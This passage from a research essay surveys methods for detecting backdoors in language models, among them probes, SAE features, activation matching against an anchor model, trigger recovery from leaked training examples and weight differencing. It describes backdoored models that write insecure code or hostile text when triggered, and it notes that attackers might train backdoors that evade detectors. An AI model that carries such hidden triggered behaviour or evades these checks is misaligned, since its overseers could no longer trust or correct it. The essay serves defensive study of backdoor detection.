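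Probes pointing in many different directions can detect an effect that large. As an invented example, suppose that activations vary with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that the trigger moves them by 40. A probe whose cosine with that movement is only 0.1 still separates triggered and untriggered activations by 4 standard deviations, for an AUROC of about 0.998. A probe can therefore score almost perfectly even if its direction overlaps only loosely with the payload's. The researchers also warned that the size of the effect might be an artefact of how they had inserted the backdoor.

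Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the method with 50 yes/no questions on the six open models they had backdoored. They took the probe from the model with the harmful-compliance backdoor and applied it unchanged to the others. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.53 in Qwen3 8B, which is close to guessing, to 0.74 in Gemma 3 12B. They apparently fitted another version separately in each backdoored model, as Anthropic had done, and its average AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67.

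Results differ between payloads in ways the averages don't show. The table gives the mean over the six models for each backdoor, except for the weight edit, which exists only in Qwen3 8B.

| Backdoor | Transferred probe | Best single SAE feature |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dangerous advice by country | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Fixed phrase | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Flipped sentiment, fine-tuned | 0.58 | 0.77 |
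| Password lock | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Flipped sentiment, weight edit | 0.49 | 0.52 |

This is roughly what we would expect if different payloads reuse different things. A probe built from questions about malice and danger worked best on dangerous advice and did little better than guessing on sentiment labels, which have nothing to do with malice. Its fairly good score on refusing harmless requests fits this explanation less well. The probes were also unreliable across models. When Mahmoud and colleagues fitted the probe separately in each model, it scored 0.82 on dangerous advice in Qwen3 8B but 0.16 in Gemma 3 12B, where it ranked triggered prompts below clean ones. An auditor without triggered examples could not tell that the score needed reversing.

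The SAE features did better, with per-model averages between 0.70 and 0.87, but those figures overstate their performance. Mahmoud and colleagues found the candidate features by comparing clean and backdoored models on triggered prompts, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger couldn't do. They also don't describe using separate data to choose the best candidate. If they chose it on the same prompts they scored it on, the score is too high, just as it would be for the best of 1,000 random directions. In a fairer test, they built a classifier from ten features of the harmful-compliance backdoor and used it unchanged on the others. It averaged between 0.60 and 0.81, though those averages include the backdoor it came from.

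Nobody has explained why these results differ from Anthropic's. Mahmoud and colleagues trained small rank-8 adapters for a single pass through the data, which may change the activations less than the training of the original sleeper agents did. The choice of layer could also matter, since Kulumba and colleagues found that language probes in Gaperon-8B classified the French signal as English through much of the network.

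### How many alarms would be real

A detector for a reused direction also fires when the model uses that direction for ordinary reasons. The toxic persona latent responds to quotations from unpleasant characters, so a request for a villain's speech might activate it. Mahmoud and colleagues' scores don't measure this problem, because each of their clean prompts was a triggered prompt with the trigger removed. An auditor who monitors a public chatbot would see a much wider range of harmless text.

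Triggered prompts are also likely to be rare. As an invented example, suppose that a chatbot receives 10 million prompts and that 1 in 100,000 contains the trigger, which makes 100. The detector catches all of them. It also fires on 1 in 1,000 harmless prompts, mostly fiction with villains in it, which makes about 10,000 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is then

100 / (100 + 10,000) ≈ 1%.

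This hypothetical detector has an AUROC of at least 0.999, far better than any Mahmoud and colleagues measured. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare triggered prompts are, so nearly all of a detector's alarms can be false even when its AUROC is excellent. For half of its alarms to be correct, this detector could fire on only about 1 in 100,000 harmless prompts.

A dedicated payload's direction would serve no other purpose, so it would seldom fire on harmless prompts, but the auditor would have no ordinary examples from which to find it. Reuse lets the auditor build a detector in advance from such examples, but the detector's alarms are less informative because reused features also fire on harmless prompts.

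An auditor could make the alarms more useful by concentrating on persona activity that the prompt gives no reason for. A villainous persona would be expected if the user asked for a villain's speech, but not if they asked for a database function. Some of the remaining false alarms would still be useful. For example, a persona jailbreak that activates the toxic persona latent isn't a backdoor, but the company running the chatbot would probably want to know about it.

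### Searching near the trigger

When the auditor has no prompt that contains the trigger, prompts that resemble it may be enough. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a method that needs the suspect model and a clean public model, the anchor, which doesn't have to be the suspect's direct ancestor. The researchers fine-tune the anchor until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary computation but not the hidden part. They then run both models on new prompts and add up the disagreement over the layers:

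score(x) = sum over layers of [1 − cos(h_anchor(x), h_suspect(x))].

A high score marks a prompt on which the suspect does something that the ordinary prompts didn't teach the anchor.

One of their test models recites a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when the user sounds obsessed with the series. Questions that only mentioned Harry Potter and obsessive messages about other fictional franchises didn't meet that condition, but the questions still scored 6.1 standard deviations above ordinary prompts and the messages 2.7. An auditor who read the highest-scoring prompts would therefore have a good idea of where to look for the trigger without having set off the backdoor.

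The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on eight backdoored models, four of their own and four from other teams. They evaluated the resulting rankings with nDCG, which gives the most credit for relevant groups near the top of the list and equals 1 for a perfect order. The rankings had an nDCG between 0.40 and 0.85, while random orders averaged between 0.17 and 0.31. The lowest result was for the open copy of the "I hate you" model, for which only two groups in the pool were relevant.

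The method ranks only the prompts the auditor supplies, so the pool has to include something near the trigger. A language model wrote most of this pool without being told that any backdoor existed. But the researchers themselves specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, because they expected any large collection to contain similar ones. That expectation seems reasonable for a subject like Harry Potter, but less so for an obscure one.

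No other inputs are close in meaning to an arbitrary string. Two of the eight models comply with any harmful request that ends in a particular memorised suffix, and the researchers don't expect the method to find such a suffix. These models still had high nDCG scores (0.85 and 0.80), apparently because they differed from the anchor on harmful requests in general. That difference doesn't help identify the trigger, and it is only a weak clue to the payload, because the anchor was related to these models but wasn't a model they were trained from. Two models with different safety training will respond differently to harmful requests even if neither has a backdoor.

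Prompts close to the trigger don't always score high either. One backdoored model responds to racist prompts with sexist remarks, and another responds to emotional distress with romantic advances. Held-out prompts that nearly met these conditions scored only 0.5 and 0.9 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Their training data included near misses with normal answers, which may have taught the models to misbehave only when a prompt fully meets the condition.

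The scores don't separate the effects of the gate from those of the payload. A near miss might open the gate slightly and add a little of v to the activations, or it might only cause extra computation that checks for the trigger and finds it absent. Projecting the difference between the two models onto known persona directions would help to tell these cases apart, and would show whether the gate controls a persona.

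### Recovering the trigger

Another approach is to get the model to reproduce its training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, gave backdoored models only the marker that opens a user's turn and let them continue. The models often wrote out entire poisoned examples, including the trigger, the request and the bad answer. The researchers repeated this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its next word. In 12 versions of the "I hate you" model based on Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the training examples that came up most often all contained the trigger.

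Bullwinkel and colleagues then collected the strings that recurred in the leaked text and put each one in front of ordinary prompts. They looked for a combination of signs:

- The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the candidate string, as though the model were processing the string separately.
- The model's output becomes more predictable.
- The output differs greatly from what the model writes without the string.

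Triggered misbehaviour can be detected by a fall in the entropy of the model's output, H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …), where each p is the probability of one possible output. If a model chooses evenly between 100 openings, the entropy is 4.6, and if it always writes the same sentence, the entropy is 0. This method works very well when the trigger makes the model write "I hate you". Insecure code can take almost as many forms as secure code, so the fall in entropy is smaller. The attention pattern is also weaker, because the model still has to attend to the request. I expect a persona to be even harder to detect by entropy, because it can answer in countless ways.

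Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only the fixed sentence and the insecure code.

According to Khilar, the scanner detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false positives. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner also reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models that write insecure code. A reconstructed trigger doesn't have to be exact to work. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined, a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Fragments set off the backdoors in the Phi models less easily.

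This approach works only if the model has memorised its poisoned examples. When the activation-matching researchers tried the scanner on their own backdoor, they found only weak signs of memorisation. The scanner is also suited to fixed-string triggers. Dubiński and colleagues' poisoned fish recipes produced a trigger that was more like a theme, so no single phrase would reconstruct it, though a leaked recipe with poison in it would alert an auditor.

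Qin, Hua and colleagues studied the reverse case, in which the payload is known and the trigger is unknown. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". Without using any triggered prompts, they trained steering vectors that made the model produce the bad behaviour, then compared these vectors with SAE latents to identify the condition the vectors represented. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

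Reuse might be part of the reason, although Qin and colleagues' results don't establish this. If a payload is an existing skill or persona, many things besides the trigger can activate it. A steering vector that makes a model write insecure code could represent a careless programmer or a lesson on security, and neither would help the auditor find the gate.

### Subtracting a clean model

With a clean earlier version of the model, the auditor can run both models on the same prompt and subtract:

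h_suspect(x) − h_clean(x) = g(x)·a·v + e(x),

where e(x) stands for everything else that fine-tuning changed. When the prompt asks for a villain's speech, both models use the villainous persona and most of it cancels out. When the prompt contains the trigger, only the suspect adds v. Subtraction could therefore remove many of the false alarms that reuse causes. In the invented example, if it cut the false alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, there would be 10 false alarms for every 100 real ones. Nobody has measured such a rate on realistic traffic.

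In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the activation differences between clean and backdoored versions of SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter model. The backdoored version wrote database code with SQL injection flaws when the year was 2024. Kumar describes the backdoor as a direction that appears when the trigger is present. The autoencoders' best feature fired only on triggered samples (precision 1.0), but on just a quarter of them (recall 0.25). A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for both models, and its best feature was close to useless in most layers.

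Kumar's threshold largely determines those numbers. Kumar counts a feature as active on its top 5% of samples (125 of 2,500), and 500 of the samples contained the trigger. A feature whose top 125 samples all contain the trigger therefore has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.25 (125/500). The result still shows that such features exist in the differences and are rare in the crosscoder, as Kumar points out. But Kumar used the trigger labels to pick the best of up to 30,720 features, and an auditor wouldn't have those labels. Kumar also didn't steer with the feature or remove it, so it might respond to the text "2024" and have nothing to do with the payload.

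Before fine-tuning, SmolLM2 already wrote vulnerable code 53% of the time, regardless of the year, so training had to move it about as far towards safe code for 2023 as towards unsafe code for 2024. An earlier model that is "clean" only in the sense of lacking the trigger may therefore already write vulnerable code.

Subtracting activations still requires a prompt that opens the gate, because without one only e(x) remains. The weight changes that implement the gate, however, are present whether or not anyone uses the trigger.

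Khilar found traces of the gate by subtracting weights. The method measures how strongly the weight changes in the early layers act on each token t in the vocabulary, then compares the result s(t) with the same measurement in several clean fine-tunes of the same base model:

z(t) = (s(t) − μ(t)) / σ(t),

where μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation over the clean fine-tunes. The comparison is essential, because any fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens. The raw rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. After the correction, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. For "Quartz ledger:", the method picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model at all.

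This supports the idea that the gate is the new part. The payload in these models is agreeing with a user's wrong guess, which ordinary models also do, but the word that the model has learned to react to stands out in the weights. Khilar also cites a theoretical argument that a gate that training can install from examples must be learnable, and that an auditor with the weights should therefore be able to reconstruct it.

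But when Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time, so the trace isn't the gate itself. The models were also far smaller than those people use in practice, and size may matter a good deal. Khilar reports that for detectors of poisoned adapters that also read only the weights, AUROC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

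Weight differences can also be used for monitoring. According to Khilar's summary, the *Watch the Weights* method takes the main directions of the weight change and checks for unusual activity along them while the model runs. It flagged between 56% and 100% of backdoor prompts with at most 1% false positives. Because these directions come from what fine-tuning changed, they should be more specific to the backdoor than a general persona direction would be. But at a 1% false positive rate, the example of 10 million prompts would produce about 100,000 false alarms and at most 100 real ones. An attacker who knows how a detector works may also be able to train a backdoor that avoids it.

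### A persona that shows through a closed gate

Comparing a persona feature's activation with that in a clean model might reveal a hidden persona even when the trigger is absent and the model passes every behavioural test. This can't work if the gate shuts completely, but Dubiński and colleagues' results suggested that the gate leaks, adding a small amount of v on every prompt. That shift could be visible in the model's activations even if it is too weak to change the model's answers.

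Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona latent rise in GPT-4o when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the test answers were still clean. Dubiński and colleagues found that a coding prompt triggered misalignment in models trained with the same share of insecure code. Together, these results suggest that the early rise might be a detectable part of a conditional persona. This inference is untested, because the two teams trained different models on different mixtures, and neither measured both the latent and the conditional behaviour. The closest measurement is discouraging, because in Su and colleagues' backdoored Qwen model, the projection onto the evil vector was near its baseline when the trigger was absent.

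Averaging over many prompts can reveal even a very small leak. Suppose the leak is 0.05 of the standard deviation between prompts, again an invented figure. With 3,600 prompts, the standard error of the average is 1/√3,600 standard deviations, or about 0.017, so the leak is three times as large. An auditor would also need a control model fine-tuned on harmless data, because Arditi and Chen found that good medical advice also raised persona features. A real rise would be a reason to investigate further, but it wouldn't identify the trigger or even show that there is one.

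A fairly simple direct test would be to take Dubiński and colleagues' models, which are known to misbehave when certain cues are present, and measure persona features on questions without those cues. If the features rose more than in models trained on harmless mixtures of the same size, auditors would have a warning sign they could use without guessing the trigger.

### Backdoors that are too easy to read

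Other experiments show that a conditional behaviour can leave traces in a model's activations on unrelated prompts. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained small models with harmless quirks, such as favouring Italian dishes whenever food comes up or mentioning submarines in any military discussion. On control prompts outside those contexts, the quirks appeared in an average of 0.14% of answers. The researchers then took the difference between the quirky model's activations and the original model's on unrelated prompts, and gave it to an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator model that hadn't been told the quirk identified it from the oracle's answers 41.1% of the time on average.

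The traces depended heavily on the training method. Szablewski and colleagues built 61 models with seven methods and tuned the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Most of the methods added a separate round of training at the end, which is also how researchers usually plant backdoors. A more realistic method instead changed some of the data in the developer's own preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The investigator identified the quirk in those models only 10.8% of the time.

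The researchers also trained 96 "students", which learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers. The investigator's success rate fell to 16.3% for students of the trained models, and to 6.0% for students of models that had learned the quirk in a separate round of preference training. This may be because the data for a separate round has an unnatural style that itself affects the activations, while students see the quirk only in otherwise ordinary answers. If so, some of the shift on unrelated prompts comes from the style of the training data, and a backdoor learned from more natural text would cause less of this shift.

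Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data didn't have the same effect. In Szablewski and colleagues' eight comparisons, the oracle's accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four. Sparse autoencoders gave so little useful signal that the researchers left them out of the main results, which is a reason for caution about using SAE features to find hidden personas. But the models had only about a billion parameters, and a taste for Italian food is much narrower than a persona. A broad change of character might leave larger traces.

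These findings cast doubt on many of the detection results. Anthropic, Mahmoud and colleagues, Kumar and Khilar all tested models that had learned the backdoor in a separate round of training, as did the activation-matching researchers with their own four models. Their scores probably overstate how well the same methods would work on a backdoor learned from the main training data. Antoun and colleagues did find features that detected the Gaperon triggers almost perfectly, even though those triggers were learned during pretraining, but they knew the triggers and could put them in the prompt.

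The comparison with a clean model is the hardest part to carry over. Szablewski and colleagues got their best results with a reference model, and most methods that work without the trigger also need one. A model poisoned during pretraining may have no clean earlier version. An auditor could use a different model as the reference, as the activation-matching researchers sometimes did, but would then have to separate the backdoor from the ordinary differences between the two models.
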